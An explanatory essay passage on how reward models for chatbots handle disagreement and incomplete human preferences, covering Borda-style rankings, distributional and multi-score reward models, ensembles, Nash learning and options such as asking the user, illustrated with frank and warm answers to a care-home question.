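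Without X, annotators compare only F+ and W+, and F+ comes first by 0.41. Adding X reverses their order, even though nobody's opinion of F+ or W+ has changed and X is nobody's favourite. F+ moves back to the top if annotators compare it with W+ more than twice as often as they compare either of them with X. The theorem assumes that annotators compare every pair equally often, that data is unlimited and that every answer has a separate score. A real reward model meets none of these conditions, so the Borda count is only an approximate guide to its ranking.

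In practice, a language model writes the answers that annotators compare, so the developer's choice of model affects how many answers like X are in the data. Koriyama and Liang (2026), in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, study a reward that depends explicitly on a reference model. The reward is an answer's average advantage over answers sampled from that model, so changing the reference model can change the ranking.

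Whether W+ is the wrong winner is debatable. F+ beats each of the others in a head-to-head vote, and *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists the fact that the Borda rule can pass over such an option as a known failing. But everyone ranks W+ first or second, while 40% rank F+ last, so a committee looking for a compromise might well pick W+. The committee, however, would know it was choosing a compromise, and would have decided for itself whether X belonged on the ballot.

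Siththaranjan and colleagues note that the rule also gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences. If the 60% who favour F+ all pretended to prefer X to W+, the average for W+ would fall from 70% to 40%, and F+ would win with 60%.

Comparisons also record little about how strongly people feel. In an example from *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025), 90% of people value one answer at 1 and another at 0.5, while the remaining 10% find the first answer offensive and value it at −10. The first answer has an average value of −0.1 and the second 0.5, but the first wins 56% of comparisons, so DPO prefers it. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always rank answers by average value from comparisons with hidden context, even with unlimited data. They add that average value isn't clearly the right goal, since it gives great influence to people with the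 most extreme preferences.

### Scores with a spread

The remedy that Siththaranjan and colleagues propose, distributional preference learning, gives each answer a range of scores in place of a single one. In one version, the model predicts a mean m and a standard deviation s for each answer, and

P(a beats b) = Φ( (m(a) − m(b)) / √(s(a)² + s(b)²) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve much like the logistic function. An answer that some people love and others hate should get a large s. In the other version, the model predicts a probability for each of several fixed score levels.

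They tested both on HH-RLHF, where some annotators had judged which answer was more helpful and others had judged which was less harmful. They trained the reward models on the two sets mixed together, without labels showing which criterion each annotator had used. They then counted how often each reward model scored a harmful answer above a safe one in response to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer. The "cautious" models in the table rank answers by the 1st percentile of the predicted score distribution instead of the mean.

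| Reward model and training data | Prefers the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard, helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard, harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and spread, both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and spread, both, cautious | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Score levels, both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Score levels, both, cautious | 13.4% | 66.2% |

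Predicting a distribution did not help by itself, since both versions ranked the harmful answer first more often than the standard model did. The improvement came from the cautious rule, which penalises answers with a wide spread. The models' predictions also revealed the mixture of training data. In the mean-and-spread version, the answers accounted for 89% of the variation in value when the model trained only on helpfulness data and 77% when it trained only on harmlessness data, but only 53% when it trained on both.

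The two criteria in this test conflict sharply, and ordinary differences between people are harder to detect. Zhang and colleagues tried the mean-and-spread version on MultiPref and HelpSteer2. It identified divided pairs only slightly better than chance (55% and 57% on the measure described earlier) and predicted annotators' choices with 53% and 57% accuracy, at least nine points below a standard model. Their own variant, which also learns from ties and from the strength of preferences, matched the standard model's accuracy and scored 62% and 58% at identifying divided pairs. A model that predicts how many annotators will give each rating reached 65% on HelpSteer2. A developer could use such a model to flag likely disputes for human review, but would miss many of them.

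The spread is also ambiguous. A mean gap of 0.25 with a combined spread of 1 gives F+ a 60% chance of beating W+, and so does a gap of 2.5 with a spread of 10. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) proves that comparisons alone can't determine this scale, and shows that adding labels for whether single answers meet two set standards can. Even with those labels, the same spread could come from people who waver or from people who firmly disagree with each other. A developer who ranks answers by their means or by the cautious rule also ends up with a complete ranking again.

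### Finding hidden groups

A more ambitious approach is to work out which groups the annotators belong to and learn a separate reward for each. In *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025) proved by counterexample that this is impossible if each person makes a single choice between two answers, no matter how many people take part. Suppose half of the population has certain weights on the answers' features and the other half has exactly the opposite weights. Then in every pair, each answer wins 50% of the time. The same happens whether the weights are strong or weak, and also if everyone is indifferent, so the choices can't be used to tell these populations apart.

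Asking people to pick the best of three answers can distinguish indifference from disagreement when pairwise comparisons can't. Suppose three answers differ only in warmth, with values of −1, 0 and 1. In one population nobody cares about warmth, and in another half the people give it a weight of 2 and half a weight of −2. Every pair splits 50/50 in both populations. But when people choose among all three, the indifferent population picks each answer a third of the time, while the divided one picks each extreme 44% of the time and the middle answer only 12% of the time. The general theorem requires scores that are a weighted sum of known features, and enough variety in those features. Rankings of several answers, like those InstructGPT's annotators made, contain this kind of information, but a loss that treats them as separate pairs doesn't use it.

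Several judgements from the same person also help if the dataset records who made them. Chidambaram and colleagues' algorithm starts with one language model per assumed group. It estimates how likely each annotator is to belong to each group from how well that group's model predicts her choices, retrains every model on the choices weighted by those probabilities, and repeats. A second step combines the models into one that keeps the worst-off group's loss as small as possible. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) gives each annotator her own weights on a handful of shared score functions instead of using fixed groups, so a few comparisons are enough to fit a new annotator. Neither method would work on HH-RLHF as published because, as *MixDPO* (2026) notes, the dataset doesn't record which of its roughly 115 annotators judged each pair.

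Even a developer who only wants the population's average needs more than one choice per person. Because the logistic curve flattens out, someone who values F+ 10 points above W+ picks it almost every time, and someone who values it 4 points higher picks it 98% of the time. Single choices hardly distinguish the two people, though the first contributes far more to the average. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, studied how many times each person must repeat a comparison before a developer can rank chatbots by average value. The number grows only with the logarithm of 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest difference in average value between two chatbots. But Chatbot Arena's January 2024 dataset had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each. The theory also treats repeats as independent, and a user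 who sees the same two answers five times will probably remember her first vote. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) uses response times instead of repeats, and proves that under its model of decision-making this recovers the average preference from anonymous annotators.

Separate rewards would let a chatbot give frank answers to people who want them and warm answers to others. They would help the daughter less if she wants both frankness and comfort and can't rank one above the other. Her choices on different days could look like those of two people from different groups.

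### When averaging is the right treatment

Some disagreement is noise. An annotator who picks F over F+ has probably overlooked the correction, and if three others noticed it, a developer is right to let them outvote her.

People also contradict themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. The rate was 74% when they had first called that answer much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better. The sample is tiny, and participants could also choose "about the same", so some of the other 32% may have changed to a tie rather than reversed.

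Still, a reversal rate anywhere near that would account for much of the disagreement between people. On a pair that splits 60/40, two different annotators disagree 48% of the time. If each would also reverse her own choice 32% of the time, the identity from Saravanan and colleagues attributes only 16 points, a third of the disagreement, to lasting differences between people. Treating the other 32 points as noise would be reasonable if each person has a stable preference that she reports imperfectly. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that only some responses reflect a stable preference. Others reflect a weak preference that depends on context, or no preference at all, in which case averaging cannot recover one.

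Developers often go beyond averaging and discard pairs on which annotators disagree. The standard public version of HelpSteer2, for example, leaves out samples with high disagreement. Such a filter helps when annotators make independent random errors. Suppose three annotators judge each pair, and each independently picks the better answer 80% of the time. They agree unanimously on 52% of pairs, and on those they are right 98% of the time. The filter therefore removes nearly half of the data but almost all of the errors. A majority vote would keep every pair and be right 90% of the time.

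Suppose the three annotators come from a population with two firm camps, and the dataset contains many pairs like F+ and W+. All three agree on only 28% of these pairs, and they favour the frank answer in 77% of those. The learned gap triples from 0.41 to 1.22, because the odds of three votes for F+ against three for W+ are the cube of the odds for one. The filter is useful for pairs such as F and F+, but for pairs such as F+ and W+ it makes a 60% majority look like a 77% one.

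The available experiments only partly test this. Zhang and colleagues found that Bradley-Terry models trained on majority verdicts predicted individual annotators' choices slightly better than models trained on every label (66.3% against 64.8% on MultiPref, and 68.3% against 67.8% on HelpSteer2). They used majority voting without a filter, and the differences are small for 500 test pairs. *PrefMoE* (2026) reports that, on simulated control tasks, a method designed to remove wrong labels did worse as the number of annotators rose from 10 to 100 with the number of comparisons held fixed. A reward model with several specialised parts, which can learn different preferences separately, was almost unaffected.

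A developer could estimate how much of a dataset's disagreement is lasting before deciding how to treat it. Two people would judge each pair in a random sample, and one of them would judge it again some weeks later. The rate at which the two people disagree, minus the rate at which people reverse their own earlier judgements, equals half the average τ across the sample. This method needs only three judgements per pair, but it wouldn't show which pairs are divided.

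## Reward models that leave some pairs unranked

A reward model that gives each answer a single score ranks every pair. The main alternative gives each answer several scores, and ranks one answer above another only if it is at least as high on all of them and higher on at least one. Economists call this Pareto dominance. Two answers stay unranked if each beats the other on some score, and count as equal if all their scores match.

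Two scores are enough for the care-home answers. Suppose one measures how well an answer helps the daughter decide and the other measures how well it comforts her. Suppose also that correcting an error raises both scores by 1.

| Answer | Helps her decide | Comforts her |
| --- | --- | --- |
| F+ | 4 | 2 |
| F | 3 | 1 |
| W+ | 2 | 4 |
| W | 1 | 3 |

F+ beats F on both scores, and W+ beats W on both. Each frank answer beats each warm one on the first score and loses to it on the second, so no frank-warm pair is ranked. A single score couldn't reproduce these results, even with a tie parameter.

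The small-improvement test also gives the right result. Correcting F doesn't lift it above W, but a bigger change can. Rewriting F+ kindly enough to raise its second score to 4 would rank it above both warm answers.

The numbers in the table are also the answers' positions in two of the six completions, F+ > F > W+ > W and W+ > W > F+ > F, with 4 for the best answer and 1 for the worst. Those two orders agree only on the pairs that annotators judged. For any partial ordering of a finite set of answers, some group of its completions agrees on exactly the pairs that the partial ordering ranks, so enough scores can always represent it.

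### The theorem for incomplete preferences

Expected utility theory makes a stronger claim, about preferences between gambles. In its standard form, a person whose preferences meet a few axioms chooses as if she were maximising the average of one utility score. One axiom is that her ranking of the options is complete. *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (Aumann, 1962) develops a version of the theory that doesn't need it.

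Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, proved what takes the place of the single utility. Suppose a person's preferences are transitive, don't change when both gambles are mixed with the same third gamble in the same proportion, and have no sudden jumps. Then there is a set U of utility functions such that

she finds gamble p at least as good as gamble q exactly when the average of u under p is at least the average of u under q, for every u in U.

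The theorem covers any finite set of answers and many infinite ones. Dubra and colleagues also prove that the set U is unique, roughly up to adding or removing scores that don't change the ranking. The average of the two scores in the table is one such score, because an answer that wins on both also wins on their average.

So if the daughter can't rank F+ and W+ but is otherwise consistent, some set of scores describes her preferences exactly. The theorem doesn't limit the number of scores or guarantee that each one matches a criterion anyone could name. It also relies on preferences between gambles, such as a 60% chance of F+ against a certainty of W, which annotators are never asked about.

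The scores can reflect different beliefs as well as different values. In *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences*, Nau shows that when the results of choices depend on unknown facts, dropping completeness leads to a set of expected utilities that can differ in both their probabilities and their values. One score for the frank answer might be based on the assumption that the daughter copes well with blunt advice, and another on the assumption that she doesn't.

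### Learning from an "incomparable" label

In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) propose a way to learn several scores from people's comparisons. A person gives each pair of action sequences one of four labels: the first is better, the second is better, they are equal, or they are incomparable. The developer must choose the number of scores in advance.

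With two scores, let g₁ and g₂ be the first item's leads over the second. Each label has a weight, and its probability is its weight divided by the sum of all four:

- first better: e^((g₁ + g₂)/2)
- second better: e^(−(g₁ + g₂)/2)
- equal: e^α
- incomparable: e^(β + γ|g₁ − g₂|/√2)

α and β set how readily the person uses the last two labels, and γ sets how much more likely she is to choose "incomparable" when the scores conflict. With one score and no "incomparable" label, this is Davidson's model of ties. Removing the tie label as well gives the Bradley-Terry model.

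The next table applies the formula to the care-home answers, with their scores tripled and with α = 1, β = 0 and γ = 0.5.

| Pair | First better | Second better | Equal | Incomparable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| F+ and F | 84% | under 1% | 11% | 4% |
| F+ and W | 22% | under 1% | 3% | 75% |
| F+ and W+ | 1% | 1% | 4% | 94% |

If the scores keep growing in the same proportions, the model's probability for each of the six verdicts approaches 100%. A tie parameter could at best give F+ an even chance of beating or tying with F.

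The extra label makes training harder. Suppose an annotator calls F+ and W+ incomparable. Leads of (6, −6) and (−6, 6) both fit the label well, each with a loss of about 0.07. At the midpoint, (0, 0), the answers are equal and the loss is 1.74. Training that starts on one side may get stuck there even if the other side fits the rest of the data better. Drago and colleagues prove that every reasonable model of the four labels has this problem once there are two or more scores.

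They also prove an error bound for scores that are weighted sums of known features. If training finds the best fit, the gap between the true and learned label probabilities shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of comparisons. If training finds only a local best fit, the bound gains a term proportional to the share of "incomparable" labels, which more data doesn't reduce. With two scores, a developer can find the best fit by solving a finite number of easier problems, but nobody has an efficient method for three.

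Even perfect data don't fully determine the scores. With two scores, the labels don't determine which is which or how large the conflict between them is. With three or more, infinitely many sets of scores fit equally well, because rotating the scores into mixtures of one another doesn't change any label's probability. Drago and colleagues guarantee less about the resulting behaviour with three scores than with two, and nothing with more than three.

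The labels do determine the sum of the scores, apart from an added constant. In the first table, the sum is 6 for F+ and W+ and 4 for F and W. A developer who wanted one number could use that sum, but it ranks F+ above W, so using it would complete the ranking again.

Drago and colleagues tested the method on a simulated expert. An agent moved around a grid of 25 squares, and the expert labelled 5,000 pairs of its paths. With two goals, reaching one corner and reaching the top row, the method recovered both fairly accurately. When the researchers added a third goal, avoiding obstacles, part of the obstacle penalty showed up in the other two scores, as the theory predicts. The simulated labels followed the model exactly, and the researchers gave the method the true value of γ. No one had to decide whether two real answers were equal or incomparable, which may be the hardest part of using the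 label.

### The case against forced choices

Most preference data have no label for pairs of answers that people can't compare. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, argue that current alignment is "flawed from the start" because developers generally make people choose between such answers.

Their argument starts with a person who has two utilities and never makes a mistake. When she chooses between incomparable options, she weighs the utilities against each other, using weights that vary a little each time. Suppose the daughter gives "helps her decide" an average weight of 0.6, with a standard deviation of 0.1. She picks F+ over W+ whenever that weight is above 0.5, which is about 84% of the time. She always picks F+ over F because F+ is better on both scores.

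Someone who assumes a single utility will conclude that the person prefers F+ and chooses wrongly 16% of the time. Benavoli and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, forced choices always look as if they came from a single utility with errors. The apparent error is largest where the person's utilities conflict most, even though the person has made no errors.

They mainly study what an AI assistant would do with such data. In their model, the assistant can act, do nothing or let the person decide. If it treats its estimate of her utility as exact and believes that she sometimes chooses wrongly, it never gains by letting her decide. If it allows for some options being incomparable and she makes no mistakes, letting her decide is never worse than acting alone.

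Experiments with people offer some support for collecting data differently. Drago and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Costa-Gomes and co-authors, in which people who could put off a choice chose more consistently than those who had to choose. A model with incomplete preferences also explained their behaviour better than the standard theory.

Forced choices still contain information, so "flawed from the start" is too strong. For example, they give the daughter's average weight of 0.6, which a developer might reasonably use if the chatbot has to pick one answer. The result about the assistant also depends on the assistant being certain of its estimate. When people make mistakes, as real people do, Benavoli and colleagues find that an overconfident assistant avoids asking even if people can report incomparability. But forced choices do lose the difference between a weak preference and a conflict,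 and a developer can't recover it afterwards from one judgement per pair.

Benavoli and colleagues also show how to learn two utilities when people may choose both options. Their method recovered the shape of both hidden utilities from 100 simulated choices among 60 items. They did not test it with human annotators.

### Ensembles that have to agree

A developer with ordinary comparisons can train several reward models and rank a pair only if all of them agree on which answer is better. This is the same rule as Pareto dominance, with each model supplying one score. The result is always a partial ordering, because if every model ranks A above B and B above C, every model ranks A above C. Majority rule can produce a cycle instead. If three models rank the answers A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B, two put A above B, two put B above C, and two put C above A.

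The earlier example of three models with different starting weights on length shows how the rule works. After three training steps, all three rank F+ above F, W+ above W and F+ above W, and they disagree about the other three pairs. That seems sensible. But after a few hundred more steps, all three rank W+ above F+, without any new comparisons. They came to agree because the extra training let their bias towards length outweigh their different starting weights.

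The models can therefore all agree because of something they share, as they did in the ensembles that turned half of a chatbot's answers into lists. They can also disagree on pairs that people would find easy. If ten models each rank 95% of easy pairs correctly, and their errors are independent, all ten are right on only about 60% of those pairs. Adding models makes unanimity harder to reach, so the developer's choice of ensemble size partly determines which pairs are ranked.

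### Reward models that report uncertainty

Other methods keep a complete ranking but rely on it less where the scores are uncertain. Banerjee and colleagues make the penalty for drifting from the starting model proportional to the variance of the reward. If two answers to a prompt have the same variance, the best policy multiplies their starting odds by

e^(score gap / (β × variance)).

With β = 0.1 and a gap of 0.5, the odds change by a factor of 148 when the variance is 1, by 3.5 when it is 4, and by 1.2 when it is 25. So the policy stays close to its starting odds where the models disagree strongly. But the method assumes that every answer has a true reward and that the scores differ from it by random error.

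In some of their experiments, a language model gave each text a range of scores, and its instructions were to widen the range if people were likely to disagree. A developer might use such ranges to abstain, by ranking one answer above another only if its range lies entirely above the other's. This fails for the care-home answers. The range for F+ would have to lie above the range for F, and the range for W+ above the range for W, while F+ overlapped with W and W+ overlapped with F. Then

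bottom of F+ > top of F ≥ bottom of W+ > top of W ≥ bottom of F+,

which is impossible. The same problem affects distributional reward models if a developer uses their spreads in this way. A range for each answer can't show that F and F+ share nearly all of their uncertainty. Several scores or several models can, because each of them compares the two answers on its own scale.

### Gaps in the data and gaps in preferences

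Drago and colleagues distinguish incomparability, which comes from a conflict between considerations, from abstention, which comes from being unsure. This resembles the earlier distinction between missing preferences and missing judgements.

More labels supply missing judgements. If ten reward models disagree about F+ and W only because nobody has compared the two, a few hundred comparisons would bring the models into agreement on a ranking that people hold.

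Suppose the models disagree about F+ and W+, and the annotators' weights vary like the daughter's. If the annotators have to choose, a few hundred comparisons will again bring the models into agreement, because each model will learn that F+ wins 84% of the time, but the annotators will still have no settled ranking. If they can answer "incomparable", more labels will increase the models' confidence that the pair has no ranking.

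A developer can't use agreement between the models to tell whether people have no preference between two answers or just never judged them. Finding out requires new labels from people who are allowed to decline to choose.

### Pairwise models without scores

Some researchers have replaced scores with a general preference model, which takes two answers as input and estimates the probability that people would prefer the first. Drago and colleagues give the example of Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and co-authors introduced in 2024. This method trains the language model towards a Nash equilibrium, a mix of answers that no other mix beats more than half the time. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, the equilibrium mixes all three answers.

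These models don't require preferences to be transitive, but they do produce a probability for every pair. They can fit the care-home labels better than a single score. If a developer counts each incomparable pair as 50%, the model can learn that F+ always beats F and beats W half the time. Any mix of F+ and W+ is then an equilibrium, and no equilibrium includes F or W.

But 50% could also mean that the answers are equally good or that people disagree about them. If nobody has compared F+ with W+, the network fills in a probability, just as a reward model would. If it gives F+ a 51% chance of beating W+ and the other probabilities stay the same, then in every equilibrium the language model writes F+ at least 98% of the time and never writes W+, unless the developer adds a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The method addresses cycles, which are a different problem from missing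 rankings.

### What a system can do at a gap

The main objection to all these methods is that a chatbot has to give some answer. If the daughter asks her question and the chatbot replies with F+, it has in effect put F+ ahead of W+, even if its reward model left the two unranked.

That is true of the single reply, but the chatbot can choose an answer without ranking it above the others. Someone who can't rank two job offers can still take one without believing it is better. Drago and colleagues cite the economist Amartya Sen, who argued that with incomplete preferences it is rational to choose any option that no other option beats. By that rule, the chatbot may write F+ or W+, but not F or W. If the ranking is completed, however, best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning can turn a slight lead into the same choice for every user.

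A chatbot that chooses freely between unranked answers when revising a draft can end up with a worse answer than it started with. It could replace F+ with W, since neither ranks above the other, and then replace W with F for the same reason, even though F ranks below F+. To prevent this, it has to remember earlier drafts and reject any new draft that ranks below an earlier one.

Adding scores also leaves more answers unbeaten. Among 16 answers with independent random scores, about 3.4 are unbeaten on average with two scores, 6.5 with three and nearly all 16 with ten. A developer who adds a score for every criterion will soon have a reward model that ranks almost no pairs.

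**Ask the user.** The chatbot could ask the daughter whether she wants a recommendation or would rather talk about how she feels. This suits her best if she knows what she wants, but takes her time. Benavoli and colleagues prove that an assistant should ask only if the expected gain outweighs the downside of asking. For example, if W+ leads by an estimated 0.2 points, with a normally distributed uncertainty of 1 point, letting her choose gains an expected 0.31 points or so. If it leads by 2 points, the expected gain is less than 0.01. This calculation assumes she has a preference to report. If she doesn't, asking lets her make the decision herself but may also burden her with it. During training, when a reward model scores huge numbers of answers, there is usually no user to ask.

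A system could **offer both answers**, so the daughter could read F+ and W+ and take what she needs from each. She would have twice as much to read, and a blunt recommendation might hurt her even with a gentle answer beside it. The method also fails when a system has to act, because an AI agent can't both book the care home and not book it.

**Training could keep the starting model's odds**, making F and W rarer without changing how often the chatbot writes F+ relative to W+. But it can't preserve the odds for all four frank-warm pairs. The logarithms of a policy's odds are linked in the same way as score gaps, so if F+ gains on F and W+ gains on W, then F+ must also gain on W or W+ on F. This matters little if F and W become rare. A bigger drawback is that the starting odds aren't neutral. If the starting model writes the warm answer nine times out of ten because of its pretraining text,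 the trained chatbot will too. If a pair is unranked only because the data lacks a comparison, the developer also misses a chance to improve the chatbot.

A developer could pick F+ by a fixed rule or at random and mark the pair as unsettled in the training data, so that later developers don't mistake the arbitrary choice for a human preference. This takes little work, but it helps the daughter only if the chatbot also tells her that another kind of answer was just as defensible, and users would soon tire of reading that after every reply. The developer also has to identify the unsettled pairs before marking them, which isn't possible with the usual two-button comparison.
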